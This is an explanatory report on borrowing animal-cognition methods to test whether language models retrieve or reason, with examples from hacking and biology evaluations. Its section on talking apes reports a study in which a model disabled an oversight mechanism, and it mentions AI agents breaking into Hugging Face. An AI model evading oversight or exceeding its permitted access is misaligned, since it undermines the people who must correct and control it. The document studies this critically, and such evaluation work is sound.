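The best-known rule for choosing between such explanations is Morgan's Canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in the 1890s. It forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one explains it equally well.

The word "killjoy" goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), which discusses the calls of vervet monkeys. A romantic might say that a monkey gives an alarm call because it wants the others to believe that a leopard is near, while a killjoy might say that the sight of a leopard simply sets off the noise. Other writers call the two camps "boosters" and "scoffers" (Halina 2015, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*).

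In "Clever animals and killjoy explanations in comparative psychology" (2010), the psychologist Sara Shettleworth argued that simple explanations deserved a better reception in the study of animal minds. She wrote in the abstract, quoted in Improbable Research's *Psychology* (2010), that biology is full of awe-inspiring complexity that arises from simple parts, as in insect societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, she argued that crows' apparent insight might come from natural habits or cues in their surroundings. She also argued that simple, unconscious processes explain more human behavior than people expect.

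Critics of Morgan's Canon object that it is often unclear which explanation is simpler. One monkey tested by Bruner and colleagues could pick the right answer to 200 four-picture problems 98% of the time with no sample shown. Storing 200 answers may take a less sophisticated mind than learning the rule "choose the same picture", but the rule is shorter. Which explanation is simpler also depends on who is solving the problem, since reciting pages of text is hard for a person but easy for a language model.

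The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another justification for the Canon, in which Morgan preferred explanations based on lower faculties because higher ones evolve from them and are therefore rarer. This reasoning doesn't apply to language models, which did not evolve. A better reason to suspect retrieval is that models have been shown to store a lot of their training text. The suspicion should therefore be strong when the answers were public before training and weak when nobody had written them down.

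Another objection is that simple explanations can be complicated in practice. In animal research, the usual killjoy explanation is associative learning, in which an animal learns to connect a cue or an action with what follows it. Buckner questions the line between such learning and cognition in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, and some associative models are now sophisticated enough to reproduce standard examples of cognition. Heyes (2012) offers a qualified defense of associative explanations in *Simple minds*. The term "approximate retrieval" has a similar problem because it can cover anything from copying an answer with one word changed to combining pieces of a hundred documents.

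Associative explanations can also be stretched to fit any result. In many experiments, chimpanzees behave as if they understood what others see and know. A skeptic can explain each result by a rule the animals have learned, but needs a new rule for every new experiment. "It must have seen something similar in training" has the same weakness when someone says it only after a model succeeds. The explanation becomes useful when it predicts which problems the model will fail to solve.

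The most serious worry, at least for dangerous capabilities, is that a bias towards simpler, "killjoy" explanations will lead people to deny real abilities. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts that the container distracted the dogs. Later studies with other tasks suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

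The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how much harm each error would do. Some philosophers make this argument about animal welfare, where wrongly denying that an animal can suffer may do more harm than wrongly assuming it can. Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually more harmful than overestimating it, so a company should treat retrieval as one hypothesis among several and should not relax its protections until it has evidence of retrieval.

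### A procedure, applied to a hacking test

The animal experiments suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. State the claimed ability precisely enough that a result could contradict it.
2. List other explanations for the performance.
3. For each one, find a situation in which it predicts a different result from the claimed ability.
4. Create that situation and see what happens.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. One explanation is that Astra can turn a known flaw in this engine into a working attack without having had access to such an attack. That claim is more precise than "Astra is good at hacking," which is too vague to test. At least four other explanations could account for the score.

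| Rival explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra recalled published attacks | It does worse on flaws that became public after its training cutoff | Compare older and newer flaws of similar difficulty |
| Astra looked the attacks up | It does worse without web access | Cut the connection and read the logs |
| Astra satisfied the automatic grader without a working attack | The attack fails when someone reruns it elsewhere | Have a person repeat it on a clean copy of the software |
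| Astra applied one standard technique to every flaw | It fails on flaws that need a different technique | Have experts sort the flaws by technique, then compare results |

OpenAI's second test, on more recent flaws, was meant to check for recall, but its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't rule it out. If Astra's training data ran to a later date and included some of the answers, it would also do better than Sol. Comparing Astra's results on the newer flaws with its own results on older ones would be more informative, provided the two sets were about equally difficult.

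Astra's two zero-days rule out the possibility that the model recalled or looked up the attacks, but it may still have used a standard technique. Even if this killjoy explanation is correct, the model isn't safe, because a familiar technique that works on an unknown flaw is still dangerous.

The procedure applies to failures as well. If Astra had done badly on the newer flaws, poor generalization would have been only one possible explanation. The newer flaws might have been harder, or the model might have refused or run out of time.

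### The case for borrowing from animal research

The fullest proposal for applying these methods to language models is by Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. A draft of *Position* sets out five principles:

1. **Design controls with an adversarial attitude.** Researchers should think of rival explanations for their own results and test them.
2. **Vary the materials.** An ability should not depend on particular pictures or wordings. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace, for instance, used seven sets of pictures to check that monkeys were judging number and not something else, such as size.
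3. **Study the kinds of failure.** How a system fails can help predict where it will fail next.
4. **Separate behavior from mechanism.** Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practice on. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, which avoids claiming that the adults understand what the pups know.
5. **Meet the system where it is.** A test should not put its subject at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the ability in question.

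Rane and her colleagues apply the principles to transitive inference, which is working out from "A is above B" and "B is above C" that A is above C. They also describe an experiment in which pigeons memorized the answers to a matching task that used only 24 pictures, but learned the general rule when an otherwise identical task used up to 768. So the variety of training problems can affect whether an animal memorizes or generalizes, and may do the same for a model.

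In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers too rarely challenge one another's explanations. Her example of such a debate is a 2007 study in which babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill. The babies usually reached for the puppet that had helped the climber instead of the one that had pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes made the climber's goal harder to recognize. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Researchers had spent years debating the explanation for an effect that may not exist. It is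 usually worth repeating an experiment before debating what caused the result, and this is much easier with models than with babies.

Voudouris and colleagues add that the comparison with animals can reveal abilities that a bad test hides. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, while a long number is split in awkward places. Models that seemed unable to do long sums improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem.

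### What went wrong with talking apes

Animal research also provides warnings. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A scheming AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. Summerfield and his colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

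The ape research seemed promising at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan for the first time she signed "water bird". She could have been making a new compound word or naming the water and then the bird, and a single anecdote isn't enough to tell which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, analyzed the recordings statistically, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest famous "sentence" was 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you", and he may simply have kept signing until he got the orange.

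Summerfield and colleagues identify four failings in the field. It was caught up in hype, and it had few safeguards against bias among researchers who had raised the animals themselves. It relied on anecdotes without proper controls. It also had no clear theory of what would count as language, or of what a simpler explanation would predict.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming. In one study, researchers told a model to pursue a goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. When the model then learned that its developers wanted something different, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, but a simpler explanation is that the model was following an emphatic instruction. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same goal without the emphasis. Summerfield and colleagues recommend fewer anecdotes,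 better control conditions, clearer theories and more caution with words that imply human-like intentions. They say better methods matter because the risk may be real.

Their review covers studies up to about the middle of 2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was real, so it no longer makes sense to treat harmful actions by agents as mainly a product of contrived scenarios. But the attack alone doesn't show why the agents did it, so researchers still need controls to find out.

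### The case against

Rane and colleagues argue that methods from animal research can be used on language models because they already work on very different species. They are responding to the view that language models use so much data, and depend so heavily on language, that comparing them with animals is not worthwhile. Their answer is fair for the general logic of controls, which isn't specific to animals.

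Researchers usually know what a laboratory monkey has learned about a task because they trained it themselves, but outsiders seldom know what was in a model's training data, which may include the test or even a paper describing its controls. But researchers can also run a model thousands of times from the same starting point and examine its internal workings, neither of which Oskar Pfungst could do when he tested the horse Clever Hans.

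Other critics object to the skepticism itself. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticize "Justaism", which dismisses language models as "just" something simple. One version holds that a model can't think because it is just a next-token predictor. But a simple training goal can produce a complicated system, and they reply that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected people for reproduction.

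They briefly discuss a version that applies to memorization. People who say a model has "just memorized" something often don't show how much it relied on memory, or explain why that is incompatible with thinking. They may also forget that humans use memory on reasoning tests. These are good objections to an unsupported claim, but weak ones to an experiment like Farrer's, which showed exactly what the chimpanzees had memorized.

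*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways of being unfair to models. One, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. In one comparison, people handled nested sentences better than models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

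Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a method can't be real competence if it differs from the human one. If a model has learned to add in a way that no person does, and its method works on numbers that weren't in its training data, the model can add. A table of stored sums would not count, because it would fail on any sum that was missing. Applying the same standard to dangerous capabilities seems clearly right, since an attack is no less harmful because a human expert would have found it differently. Evaluators should therefore test how widely a method works rather than how closely it resembles a human's.

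### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked directly for unintended methods. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models for both the rule and the finished grid, then compared the results with human results from an earlier study.

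| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| Humans | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle. The models received each color as a number, and the numbers were supposed to be arbitrary. Claude's rule was to find the least common numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but it could fail if someone numbered the colors differently.

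The difference between models and people is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers could not classify the rules behind roughly 19% of the humans' correct grids. In the unlikely case that all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts with numbers. All three models are also old now.

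A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. The rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, which suggests but doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. When they ran a subset of the puzzles three times, a model's stated rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. We therefore can't assume that a model solves a given puzzle in one fixed way.

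When the models were given pictures instead of numbers, accuracy alone underestimated their grasp of the concepts rather than overestimating it, as it had with numbers. The researchers judged that o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, but it produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

Beger and colleagues acknowledge that an unintended rule is not necessarily a bad one. To find out whether a model's rule is bad, researchers can give the model more grids that follow the same intended rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model tested, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

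Some of those failures could be slips. A model that knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten grids right only about 35% of the time. But incomplete rules probably contribute too. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on the puzzles themselves. It fully solved 2% of them with three examples of each puzzle and 58% with 24, much as the pigeons learned the general rule when they had more pictures.

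The researchers then examined the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when the puzzles differed in other ways. A puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure fell only to 72% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike, which suggests that the model represents something more general than the appearance of the grids. But Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses this information to produce its answers. They suggest altering the internal activity to see whether the answers change, much as Pfungst moved his head on purpose.

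## Testing transfer to unfamiliar versions of a problem

A transfer test uses new items that keep the underlying problem but change the features a memorized answer would depend on. A model's score should drop on the new items if it has only memorized answers, and stay about the same if it has a general method. Researchers who study animals have used such tests for decades and found that both passes and failures can be misleading.

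### How pigeons learned a rule

Bodily, Katz and Wright (2008), cited in *Position*, found that pigeons memorized the answers to a matching task when it used 24 pictures but learned the matching rule when it used up to 768. Each display showed a sample, the matching picture and one wrong choice. With the larger sets, the birds eventually did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones.

This may be because learning the rule becomes easier than memorizing the displays once there are enough of them. A task with n pictures has 2n(n − 1) possible displays, because any picture can be the sample, any other can be the wrong choice, and the right choice can be on either side. That makes 1,104 displays for 24 pictures and more than a million for 768.

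*Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, by Katz, Wright and Bodily, describes similar experiments in which animals judged whether two pictures were the same or different. The training sets ranged from 8 to 128 pictures for monkeys and from 8 to 1,024 for pigeons. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports a later version of the test with nutcrackers, which belong to the crow family. After training on only eight pictures, the nutcrackers could partly transfer what they had learned to new pictures, which the other species had not done. Their accuracy on new pictures then rose by about the same amount each time the training set doubled.

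Katz and colleagues conclude that species may differ more in how quickly they learn such concepts than in whether they can. An animal that fails a transfer test after one course of training may therefore still be able to learn the concept. Similarly, a language model that fails on unfamiliar versions of a dangerous task might pass after training on more varied examples.

### What makes a transfer test convincing

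One of Katz and colleagues' three conditions for a convincing pass is that the new items differ from the training items in ways that matter to the animal, which is hard to arrange. In one early experiment, pigeons trained with red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue. But *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so the new colors were not really new to them. Changing the cell line in a troubleshooting question may likewise leave the question just as familiar to a language model.

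The tester should also avoid repeating the new items, because an animal can learn the answers during the test. A language model can too if the tester gives it feedback within one conversation. If the tester publishes the items, later models may train on them.

The last condition is that the animal must do as well on new items as on old ones. Suppose a pigeon gets 90% right on familiar pictures and 70% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. It might use the rule on half the trials and guess on the rest, which would average 70%. Or it might not know the rule and respond instead to chance resemblances between new and old pictures. It might also rely partly on the rule and partly on memory. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes a group of pigeons that showed moderate amounts of both rule learning and memorization of the displays.

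This condition can be too strict. Pigeons are wary of anything new, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that their accuracy usually drops at first when new items appear, whether or not they know the rule. An odd format or an unusual symbol can also disrupt language models, though not through wariness. A partial drop is therefore a reason to run more tests, and the tests on GPT-4o show that the choice of tests matters a great deal.

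### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Transitive inference is one of the most widely used transfer tests in animal research. The animal learns only how neighboring items in an order compare (A over B, B over C), and the tester then presents items it has never seen together, such as A and C.

In *Transitive inference in animals*, Allen explains why short chains make a poor test. An animal rewarded for choosing A over B and B over C will probably choose A over C, but this takes no inference, because A has always been rewarded and C never has. In a chain of five, B and D are each rewarded half the time, so the choice between them is more informative. Even then, B may benefit from having been paired with A, which is always rewarded. In one experiment, pigeons learned to choose A over B, with a reward every time, and C over D, with a reward half the time. They tended to prefer B to D, although nothing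 in the training ranked one against the other. A chain of seven makes this simpler explanation less plausible, because the tester can compare C with E, neither of which has been paired with an end item.

Rane and her colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on chains of seven items. In the first experiment, they stated the order of all six neighboring pairs in one prompt and then asked about every possible pair. They varied the wording ("bigger than" or the symbol >) and the items. The draft of *Position* reports these results:

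| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Very short chains (A against C, B against D) | 100% |
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of eight characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Neutral words, with the order learned by trial and error | 40% |

The random strings are the cleanest control because GPT-4o could not have known their order. The fall from 97% to 92% suggests that knowing the sizes of animals helped only a little. Reversing the animals is a harsher test because the model's knowledge then favors the wrong answer. The 78% result therefore reflects both the loss of that knowledge's help and interference from it.

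The trial-and-error version copied the way researchers test animals. GPT-4o saw two words, chose one, and learned only whether the choice was "correct" or "incorrect". It saw each of the six neighboring pairs ten times and mastered them within three to five trials. Rane and her colleagues then tested it on new pairs, such as the second word against the sixth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with different pairings. Accuracy on the new pairs fell to 40%, which they considered roughly chance.

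The conclusion that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference is stronger than the evidence supports, because the last version changed several things at once. The premises were spread over 60 exchanges, and the model wasn't told that the words had a single order. Without such an order, A can be correct against B and B correct against C while A is wrong against C, as happens in rock-paper-scissors.

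*Transitive inference in non-humans?* (Phillips, 2022) discusses a similar gap in research on animals. Animals usually learn the pairs slowly through rewards, while adults hear or see the premises once and must combine them immediately. Some researchers think these tasks test two different abilities. GPT-4o did well on the version usually given to people and badly on the one usually given to animals. Researchers could next tell the model that the words have one fixed order and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy recovered, the lack of that assumption would explain most of the fall.

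### What the pattern of mistakes can show

People, monkeys and pigeons are usually more accurate on pairs that are further apart in the order. For example, they do better on B against F than on B against D. This is called the symbolic distance effect. The usual explanation is that the learner has stored a rough position for each item, as if on a number line, and distant positions are harder to confuse.

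If a model reasons step by step, its accuracy should fall as problems require more steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a two-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time and a six-step chain about 74%. The pattern of mistakes can therefore help show whether a model retrieved its answers or reasoned them out, even when the overall score can't.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, used this difference to test 22 open-weight language models, ten of which had been trained to reason before answering. In the familiar version, the models compared things like the populations of countries, with no information in the prompt. In the new version, the prompt gave a made-up ranking of people by height as ten pairs of neighbors, in scrambled order. In 15 of the 18 models that did better than chance on familiar rankings, accuracy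 rose with distance for familiar rankings and fell with distance for new ones, as predicted. Forty human participants showed the same reversal on a similar task.

GPT-4o had shown the ordinary distance effect even with random strings, which seems to contradict this. The end items, which Rane and her colleagues included in their first experiment, may explain the discrepancy. In a chain of seven, the most distant pair is the two ends, and an end item is easy because it is always on the same side of a comparison. Russin and colleagues found that some models did better near the ends, so they used chains of eleven and asked only about the middle seven.

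Russin and colleagues also gave the models orderings that contradicted what they knew, much like the reversed animals. When the models had to answer immediately, they did better with true orderings than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy on reversed orderings in 98 of the 110. This suggests that reasoning can overcome misleading knowledge, at least for simple problems. An evaluator who makes a model answer immediately may therefore mistake a lack of time to reason for a lack of ability. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, are well behind today's best, and received the premises as statements, so the study doesn't show how newer models would do on the trial-and-error version.

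To check that two separate methods were involved, the researchers altered the internal workings of one model, Qwen3-32B. When they erased the part of its activity that encoded the familiar order, it did worse on familiar comparisons but could still reason about new ones. When they disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads (components that bring in information from elsewhere in the text), it did worse on new comparisons but could still make familiar ones. These results are much stronger evidence for two methods than the distance effect alone.

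Neither method is simple recall. Someone who knows roughly how big windmills and toasters are can compare them without having read the comparison. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) reports that small models trained only on neighboring pairs formed an internal number line and could rank distant pairs correctly. Even when the models made almost no mistakes, they were more confident about distant pairs than about closer ones. Confidence could therefore help evaluators when a model makes too few mistakes for them to be informative.

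A perfect score on neighboring pairs can also come from copying. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on prompts that listed every neighboring pair and then asked about one of them. The models learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and repeat its answer. They did no better than chance on pairs that were not in the prompt, unless the pair included an end item. Models of the same design learned to make the inference when the training questions included distant pairs.

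Variety in training matters for these models much as it did for the pigeons. Russin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 100 orders and changed how often each one appeared. Models trained mostly on a few orders memorized them but did badly on new ones, while models trained on all 100 equally often handled new orders well but memorized the old ones less reliably. Over a range between these extremes, models did well at both, so evidence of memorization doesn't rule out that a model can also generalize.

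### Five ways to change a question

Suppose the original question is "How much 20% salt solution do you need to make 200 ml of 5% solution by adding water?" The answer is 50 ml. An evaluator can change this question in at least five ways, each ruling out a different alternative explanation for a correct answer.

| Change | Example | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers or names | How much 30% solution do you need to make 300 ml of 4% solution? (40 ml) | The model remembered "50 ml" |
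| Paraphrase | Your brine is four times too strong, and you want 200 ml at the right strength. How much brine do you start with? (50 ml) | The model recognized the wording |
| Altered premise | How much 20% solution do you add to 200 ml of water to get 5% solution? (about 67 ml) | The model gave the answer to a similar question |
| Counterfactual rule | Suppose half the salt vanishes whenever you add water. How much 20% solution do you need now? (100 ml) | The model followed a familiar procedure without checking that it applied |
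| Another field | A fund is 40% shares and the rest cash. How much of it, topped up with cash, makes a $10,000 portfolio with 10% in shares? ($2,500) | The model knows the method only in the setting of salt solutions |

Changing a problem's numbers and names is the easiest variation to automate. Two benchmarks from 2024, GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic, made tests of this general kind well known. GSM1k consists of new school arithmetic problems written in the style of an older public set. GSM-Symbolic turns problems from that set into templates that a computer can fill with new details. Both were useful for testing the models of the time, but a model that has learned the dilution formula or seen thousands of dilution problems will easily pass this kind of test.

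Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 multiple-choice questions. One was a paraphrase, and the other was an indirect version that described key people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. With indirect wording, accuracy fell most on law and ethics questions, by 19.8 points each.

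These drops are consistent with memorized wording, but the study has problems. The breakdown by subject implies an average drop of 11.5 points on the indirect versions, instead of the reported 7.0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 29% on the originals, which is close to guessing and probably reflects a fault in the scoring. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. Indirect questions also add the step of working out what the description refers to. Without a group of people who answered both versions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from that step.

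An altered premise is more informative because wrong answers can also show whether a model is repeating the original answer. If a model answers "50 ml" to the question about adding salt solution to 200 ml of water, it has probably given the answer to the original, since an arithmetic slip would be unlikely to produce exactly that number. Evaluators should therefore count how often a model gives the old answer, as well as how often it is wrong. In the small models that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch, immediate answers to reversed orders were right less often than the roughly 50% expected from guessing for all but neighboring pairs, which suggests that the models were often giving the old answers.

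Counterfactual rules go further by changing the facts or conventions that the solver normally relies on. Melanie Mitchell describes a well-known example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one type of problem, the solver had to work out what pqrs should change to if abc changes to abd. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then invented alphabets with some letters out of order or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. This was good evidence that those models depended on the ordinary alphabet, but the models are now several generations old.

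A counterfactual question must also make clear which rule the solver should use. Someone told that a mouse is bigger than an elephant may reasonably assume the statement is a mistake. Russin and colleagues therefore told the models to rely only on the comparisons given, not on outside knowledge.

Moving the method to another field is the most demanding change, and its results are the hardest to interpret. A model may fail the question about the fund because it doesn't know how funds work. Success can also be ambiguous, as in the pigeon research. In one experiment, pigeons learned to match shapes and then did well at matching colors. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* regards this as more convincing than transfer between colors. But *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* objects that pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly anyway, so practice with shapes may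 not have helped. A comparison group that had never practiced with shapes would have shown whether it did.

### Measuring the drop against experts

Suppose a model gets 80% of the original questions right and 62% of the variants. Some of this 18-point drop may have nothing to do with retrieval, because the variants may simply be harder. To estimate how much harder, evaluators can give both sets to experts who have not seen the questions before. If the experts fall from 70% to 64%, then:

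excess drop = (80 − 62) − (70 − 64) = 12 percentage points

The excess drop is the part that the experts' results don't explain. Before blaming it on retrieval, the evaluator has to check that it isn't chance. If each of the four percentages comes from 200 independent responses, the standard error of the excess drop is:

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 200] ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

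The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 25 points. The true excess could be zero or very large, so the result is inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real excess of 12 points, the evaluator would need about 455 responses for each percentage. Ten attempts at each of 20 questions would not count as 200 independent responses, because attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

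Pairing the questions is a cheaper way to get a clearer result. The evaluator writes one variant of each original and looks at how the two results in each pair differ. If b is the share of pairs in which only the original is right, c is the share in which only the variant is right, and n is the number of pairs, then:

variance of the drop = [b + c − (b − c)²] / n

Suppose b is 22% and c is 4% for the model, while b is 12% and c is 6% for the experts. The drops are still 18 and 6 points. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the excess falls to about 4.5 points, and the interval becomes roughly 3 to 21 points. The same percentages now give fairly good evidence of an excess drop. The estimate is more precise because in many pairs both answers are right or both are wrong, so a question's general difficulty no longer adds noise.

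An expert who has just solved the original will probably find its variant easier, so different experts should answer the two versions. Pairing then helps less, because experts differ in skill. The same model can answer both versions in separate conversations, as long as it keeps no memory between them.

Drops measured in percentage points can be misleading when scores are close to 100%. If a model falls from 98% to 92% and experts fall from 70% to 60%, the model's drop is smaller, but its errors have quadrupled while the experts' have grown by only a third. Evaluators should report error rates as well, especially for strong models.

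The score on the variants also matters by itself, because reporting only the drop could make a dangerous model look harmless. In the main example, the model gets 62% of unfamiliar questions right and the experts get 64%. Even if all 12 points of the excess came from memorized answers, the model would still be nearly as good as the experts on questions it hadn't memorized.

### Drops without retrieval, and retrieval without drops

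Comparing a model with experts corrects only for difficulties that the two share. For example, replacing letters with symbols may hardly bother a person but change how a model divides the text into tokens. The model's score would then drop more than the experts' because of the format. Researchers can check for this by putting the same symbols in an easy question that needs no inference, and if the model fails that too, the variant was a bad test.

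People also do worse when a question conflicts with what they know. In a second experiment by Russin and colleagues, participants read statements that put nine animals in a shuffled order of weight, then judged which of two was heavier according to the statements. For animals more than one step apart in that order, they were right 83–87% of the time when the answer agreed with reality and 56–61% when it didn't. These figures exclude 17 people in this group who did no better than chance. Few would conclude from these results that the participants can't reason, so a similar drop in a model shouldn't be taken as proof that the model can't.

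A hint can sometimes show whether a model has the ability being tested. Geerts and colleagues asked seven language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, where "bigger than" can loop back to the start, so the inference fails. Every model except the smallest did better with the number line, which helped most when the order didn't match real-world knowledge. If a short hint that doesn't contain the answer restores a model's score, the model probably had the ability but didn't use it. This matters for safety because a malicious user could give the same hint.

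Conversely, a steady score does not prove generalization. The copying models that Geerts and colleagues trained would have passed a transfer test that used only pairs with an end item. A language model can similarly pass by using a template, a stored solution with blanks for the details. Changing the numbers in a dilution problem only changes what goes into the blanks. Developers can also generate thousands of variants for training, and a model trained on them will be prepared for new ones.

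Evaluators can find the limits of a template by changing the structure of the problem. They can add a second dilution, leave out a necessary fact or make the usual formula inapplicable, and see where the model starts to fail. Adding steps gradually is more informative than making one large change, because it shows whether performance declines slowly, as it would if small errors accumulated, or drops sharply as soon as the problem no longer fits the template.

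These changes matter most for new threats, where the evaluator needs to know whether the model can go beyond the template. Variants that change only the details within the template are poor evidence of that.

### Variants of hacking and biology tasks

OpenAI's second hacking test for Astra was a kind of transfer test, but it used newer flaws instead of altered versions of the old ones, so the evaluators could not compare results pair by pair. Tasks newer than the model's training data are useful for other reasons, but altered copies of the same task allow a more controlled comparison.

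Software is well suited to these tests because evaluators can change a program and check the result automatically. Renaming parts of the program tests whether the model depends on familiar names, and rearranging the code without changing what it does tests whether the model depends on a familiar layout. Repairing the flaw changes the premise, so the right answer becomes that the attack doesn't work. A model that still describes the published attack is probably reciting it. Evaluators should run each altered program to check that the flaw is present or absent as intended, since a small edit can accidentally make an attack easier or impossible.

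In biology, checking the right answer to a variant usually takes an expert and sometimes an experiment. Troubleshooting questions are a good place to start because changing one observation can change the likely cause. Suppose a laboratory tries to copy a piece of DNA and gets nothing. If a control sample known to work also fails, the problem is probably the chemicals or the machine, but if the control works, the problem is probably the sample. A model that gives the same advice in both cases has failed to account for the control result. Evaluators can write such pairs of questions about harmless organisms to avoid creating new instructions for dangerous ones.

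Refusals can distort the comparison in both fields. A paraphrase that sounds more alarming than the original may lead the model to refuse, which would look like poor transfer. Milder wording could hide a real drop in performance by reducing refusals. Evaluators who can't test a version of the model without refusal training should at least report refusals separately for the originals and the variants.

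## Counterbalancing and removing the question

A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question that no model has seen before, for instance if the right option is usually the longest. Evaluators can address this by counterbalancing, which means arranging test items so that an irrelevant feature, such as an option's length or position, occurs equally often with right and wrong answers. They can also remove the question and measure how many answers a model gets right from the options alone.

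### How two monkeys showed that they could judge number

Brannon and Terrace (1998), in *Ordering of the Numerosities 1 to 9 by Monkeys*, trained two rhesus monkeys, Rosencrantz and Macduff, to touch four pictures on a screen in order of how many elements they contained, from one to four. But number usually varies with some other property. If all the elements are the same size, four of them cover more of the screen than one does, so a monkey could get the order right by comparing areas. Keeping the total area fixed creates a new cue, as *Position* explains, because the elements then get smaller as their number grows.

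Brannon and Terrace therefore used seven types of picture sets, each equally often. One type kept element size equal and another kept total area equal. The others used random sizes, clip art, or mixtures of sizes, shapes and colors. Neither total area nor element size gave the right order in all seven types.

The monkeys saw each of the 35 training sets at least 60 times, so they could have memorized those. The test used 150 new sets, each shown only once. Accuracy was 60% when the elements were the same size and 57% when the total area was the same, so the monkeys can't have been relying mainly on area. Accuracy fell to 24% when size, shape and color all varied, a drop that a single average over the seven types would have hidden. That is still far above the 4% expected from random touching (1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2). The drop may mean that the monkeys used size as an extra clue when they could, or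 that the varied pictures were harder to take in.

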